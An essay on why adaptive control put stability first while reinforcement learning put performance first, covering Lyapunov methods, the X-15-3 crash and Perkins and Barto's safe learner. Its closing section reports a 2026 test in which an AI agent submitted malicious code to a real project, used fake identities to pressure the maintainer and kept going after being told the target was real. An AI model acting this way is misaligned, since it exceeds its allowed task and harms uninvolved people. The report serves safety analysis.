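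In 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described the central difficulty as "dual control". A controller has to probe the system to learn about it while acting cautiously to keep it stable. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare this to exploration and exploitation in reinforcement learning. The comparison is inexact because caution protects stability, whereas exploitation collects reward.

An early method, the MIT rule of 1958, adjusted a controller's settings in whichever direction reduced the current error. Engineers soon found that it could make a system unstable, especially if there was a delay between measuring the error and adjusting the settings. A simpler controller shows why delay matters. Suppose that on each step it removes 120 per cent of the error it measures. If the measurement is up to date, the error changes sign and shrinks to a fifth of its size on each step. If the measurement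 is one step old, the error oscillates, and the swings grow by about 10 per cent per step.

In the 1960s, researchers began to base their adjustment rules on Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function gives each state a number that keeps falling until the system reaches its target. For a system that follows the rule xₜ₊₁ = xₜ/2, one such function is V = x², because each step cuts it to a quarter. Perkins and Barto compare a Lyapunov function to the energy of a rolling ball. Friction steadily drains this energy, so we know the ball will stop even if we can't say where.

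The same idea works when the controller is adjusting itself. Let x be the difference between a room's temperature and its target, and suppose that

dx/dt = ax + u

where u is the heating or cooling and a is unknown. The controller sets u = −kx and raises k at the rate x². To prove that this is stable, let k* = a + 1 and V = ½x² + ½(k − k*)². Then

dV/dt = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = −x²

V never increases, so x and k stay bounded, and x goes to zero. The proof holds for every value of a, and the controller does not need to identify a.

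According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, researchers in adaptive control looked for a stable solution first, then tried to estimate the unknown parameters, and left optimisation until last. Estimating and controlling a system at the same time made the optimal solution intractable. Early reinforcement learning theorists also simplified a problem that was too hard to solve whole, but they gave up stability instead of optimality.

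Stability also doesn't guarantee safety. Suppose a = 5, the room starts 1 degree from its target and k starts at 0. The difference grows to about 5.1 degrees before k is large enough to bring it down. The theorem still holds, but anything in the room that can't survive a 3-degree difference is ruined. Explicit limits of this kind came late in adaptive control too. Annaswamy and Fradkov cite work from 2009 onwards that handles them with functions that grow without bound as the system approaches a limit.

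### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was an American rocket-powered research aircraft that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke apart in the air, killing the pilot.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky examined how the controller might have contributed to the crash. They had published a reconstruction in a 2008 conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*.

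The MH-96 controller adjusted its gain, which is how strongly it reacted to an error. A high gain makes an aircraft follow commands closely, but too high a gain makes it oscillate. The controller measured oscillations at about half a cycle per second, lowered the gain when they became too strong, and otherwise raised it. This kept the aircraft close to instability to get the best performance. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with fixed gains.

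The accident began with an electrical disturbance at 85,000 feet, after which the aircraft slowly drifted off its heading. At its peak of 266,000 feet it was pointing 15 degrees to the right, and on the way down it went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. The pilot recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was now upside down in a dive. The controller began to oscillate, which prevented further recovery, and the aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet.

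Dydek and colleagues had no flight recordings from the accident, so they worked from the radio conversation between the pilot and the ground. They simulated the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, entered a spin and showed the controller's oscillation. But it never recovered from the spin, probably because the simulation didn't include the pilot's recovery techniques.

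They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern controller based on stability theory, which completed the manoeuvre despite the same fault. The simulation supports the conclusion that a controller with a stability proof could have coped with one plausible cause of the crash. It does not support their broader conclusion that all of the flights would have been safe with such a controller, because they designed theirs to handle a loss of control effectiveness and knew which accident it had to prevent.

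The crash also can't have started the turn to stability, because Annaswamy and Fradkov's chronology lists earlier papers on Lyapunov methods, from 1963, 1965 and 1966. Dydek and colleagues attribute the turn more broadly to "sobering lessons of tradeoffs between stability and performance". By their account, adaptive control also began with the hope of better performance, and engineers made stability central after seeing adaptive systems fail.

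### Rohrs's counterexamples

Proofs of stability also depend on their assumptions. In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that adaptive controllers with such proofs could become unstable under small disturbances or when the model left out some of the real system's dynamics.

In the room controller, for example, the gain k rises at the rate x², so it can never fall. If draughts keep disturbing the temperature, x never settles at zero and k keeps rising. This does no harm in the model, where a higher gain only corrects errors faster. But a real heater takes time to respond, and once k is high enough, the delay makes the temperature swing more and more widely.

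The theorem remained true, but its assumptions didn't hold in the systems where engineers wanted to use it. Regret bounds have the same weakness in environments with permanent traps. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe later repairs to the control theorem. Some researchers added a correction that pulls the controller's settings back when they drift or keeps them within fixed limits. Others showed that the controller remains stable if the signals it receives vary enough, compared with the disturbances, to reveal the system's true parameters.

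A controller without such varied signals can appear to work for a long time while its parameters drift, until the system becomes unstable and produces a burst of large errors. The instability produces more informative data, so the parameters readjust and the errors shrink again. Too little probing can therefore also be dangerous, as Feldbaum's description of dual control implies.

### Reinforcement learning as adaptive optimal control

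In 1991, Sutton and colleagues related reinforcement learning to this work by dividing control problems into two classes. In regulation and tracking, the designer knows which path the system should follow, and the key issue is stability. In optimal control, the designer knows only what to maximise, and the system has to find the path itself. Almost all adaptive methods addressed regulation and tracking. Optimal control had recently received less attention because tracking was more tractable and gave more reliable controllers in many applications.

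"Reinforcement Learning Is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control" (Sutton, Barto and Williams, 1992) presented reinforcement learning as a way to tackle optimal control problems, which research on adaptive control had neglected. Earlier adaptive methods for these problems were mostly "indirect": they estimated a model of the system and used it to recalculate the best controller at every step. This takes a lot of computation when the system is nonlinear. Q-learning is "direct" because it learns the values of actions without a model.

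This choice of problem made stability a less obvious goal. When an aircraft has to follow a known path, staying close to it avoids most dangers, so a proof of stability covers much of what an engineer means by safety. But a robot that has to discover how to walk has no known path to follow.

Annaswamy and Fradkov point out a further difficulty. Reinforcement learning judges a controller by its average performance over possible disturbances, usually estimated from samples. They argue that this leaves the conditions for stability only partly checked, or violated. The proof for the room controller, by contrast, covers every path the temperature can take in the model.

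### Perkins and Barto's safe learner

Perkins and Barto combined the two approaches in 2002, building on *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2000), a report they had written with Sascha Engelbrecht. Barto was one of the founders of reinforcement learning and a coauthor of the 1991 paper, so the idea came from within the field.

In their method, an engineer finds a Lyapunov function L for the task and designs several controllers that all lower L. The learner only chooses which controller to use at each moment. If every available action lowers L by at least Δ or takes the system into the target region, the system must reach that region within L/Δ steps, rounded up. If L starts at 10 and Δ = 0.5, that is at most 20 steps, however badly the learner chooses. L also never rises above its starting value along the way, so the system can't stray far from the target.

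Random disturbances may make it impossible to guarantee that L falls on every step. For this case, Perkins and Barto proved a second theorem, which states that if L has an upper limit and always has at least some fixed chance of falling by Δ, the system reaches the target with probability 1. This is a weaker safety guarantee because it doesn't limit how long the system takes or rule out L rising along the way.

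The experiment used a simulated robot arm with three joints. One learner chose among controllers that all lowered L. The other had the same number of controllers, but some of them did not always lower L. The table gives results without random disturbances, and lower costs are better. In tests the learners always used the controller that looked best, while in training they also took random actions.

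| Measure | All controllers lower L | Some may not |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost in early tests | 445 | 2,219 |
| Average cost in late tests | 320 | 284 |
| Average cost in late training | 353 | 442 |
| Highest cost of a single test | 2,412 | 244,510 |

The constrained learner did far better at the start, and the cost of its worst test was about a hundredth of the other learner's. Its final policy had a cost about 13 per cent higher than the other learner's, because the constraint excluded some good behaviour. But it still had a lower cost in late training, when the learners were taking random actions, because a random choice among safe controllers does little damage.

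To use the method, an engineer must know the system well enough to find a Lyapunov function. Perkins and Barto acknowledged that the dynamics were known in their examples, so a learner could have trained in simulation, where safety during learning would not have been an issue. They conjectured that a single Lyapunov function might work for a whole class of systems, which would keep a learner safe even if the exact system were unknown.

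They also criticised the rest of their field, writing that it was "a mistake to ignore" the tools control engineers had developed. In 2018, Chow, Nachum and colleagues applied Lyapunov functions to constrained MDPs in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, aiming to keep a learner safe during both training and use.

### Which explanations the comparison supports

The wish for general theorems gains the most support as an explanation. Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that the guarantees of adaptive control depend on prior information, such as the order of the system (roughly, how many numbers describe its state) and whether a control pushes its output up or down. If the room controller's heating and cooling were swapped, raising k would make the temperature diverge faster. Engineers normally know which connection is which, and this knowledge plays the same role as knowing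 the right door. Annaswamy (2023), in *Adaptive Control and Intersections with Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts the strict guarantees of adaptive control for specific model structures with the much broader range of systems that reinforcement learning can handle.

Perkins and Barto's work supports the same conclusion. Like many other reinforcement learning researchers, they worked in simulation, and they obtained a safety guarantee once they assumed detailed knowledge of the system.

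The comparison with adaptive control also supports the explanation based on simulators. Adaptive control was developed largely for aircraft, where instability could kill someone, while many early reinforcement learners played games. The influence of learning theory is harder to judge, because the two fields differed in their parent disciplines, their applications and the assumptions their researchers accepted, and a single comparison can't separate these causes.

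Adaptive control theorists left optimisation until last, which counts against a general rule that algorithms must work before anyone can make them safe. But safety and basic competence overlapped in that field, because a stable tracking controller also did its job of bringing the error to zero. Reinforcement learning had no such overlap, so its theorists had more reason to treat the two separately.

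The comparison helps explain the assumption that reward covers harm. Engineers who track a known path can measure deviation from it directly. For researchers who had only an objective, the obvious choice was to count damage as part of that objective, as Sutton and colleagues did.

### Was it a sensible order?

Those who defend the order can point out that confidence sets, mistake bounds and convergence proofs from the older work all became parts of later safety guarantees. Learning good behaviour from experience was hard enough without a limit on harm, and such a limit was impossible to guarantee in general. The best-known applications of the time carried little physical risk. Starting with stability might also have confined the field to systems with a known structure, and Sutton and colleagues turned to reinforcement learning because existing adaptive methods rarely dealt with optimal control.

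Critics can reply that putting performance first affected the algorithms. R-MAX and UCRL2 assume the best about anything unfamiliar, nearly the opposite of what a cautious learner should do. Later researchers often had to reverse this optimism for costs or dangerous actions rather than simply add a limit on harm. The definition of a poor step, which ignores damage already done, was still in use in 2025. Tools for another approach, such as risk-sensitive objectives and constrained MDPs, already existed when these algorithms were developed, and Perkins and Barto showed in 2002 that a safety constraint could even speed up early learning.

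The defence is stronger for the years before about 2002, when theorists were still establishing that learning in a general MDP was possible in a reasonable time. After that the critics have the better case. By then Brafman and Tennenholtz had described the problem of the irreversible first choice, and Perkins and Barto had shown one kind of knowledge that could solve a version of it. How much knowledge a learner needs to be safe was a precise mathematical question that theorists could have studied without trying to prove safety in every environment, but they mostly left it alone for another decade. It is hard to say how much the delay mattered, because that depends on what they would have found and whether anyone would have used it.

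### AI agents and the simulator premise

The argument that failure in a simulator does little harm holds only if the learner's actions stay inside the simulator. A backgammon program can affect only the game, but some current AI agents can affect the outside world because they can use the internet.

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which was a finished model rather than one in training. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the testers had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters, and agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Kumari (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the task was to retrieve information from a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, the model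 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the attack did not succeed.

AISI examined the causes in October 2026 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Kumari reports that the model continued the attack even when the investigators told it that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, and that its reasoning often treated real targets as simulated. When Anthropic restarted the model from one point in the record, the model began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

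Nobody was training the model at the time, so the incident isn't direct evidence of how often learners cause harm while they explore. It does show that a simulated task can have real victims if the agent is connected to the outside world. The old premise still holds for a learner in a sealed simulator, but the designers of an agent with internet access have to make sure that the simulator really is sealed.
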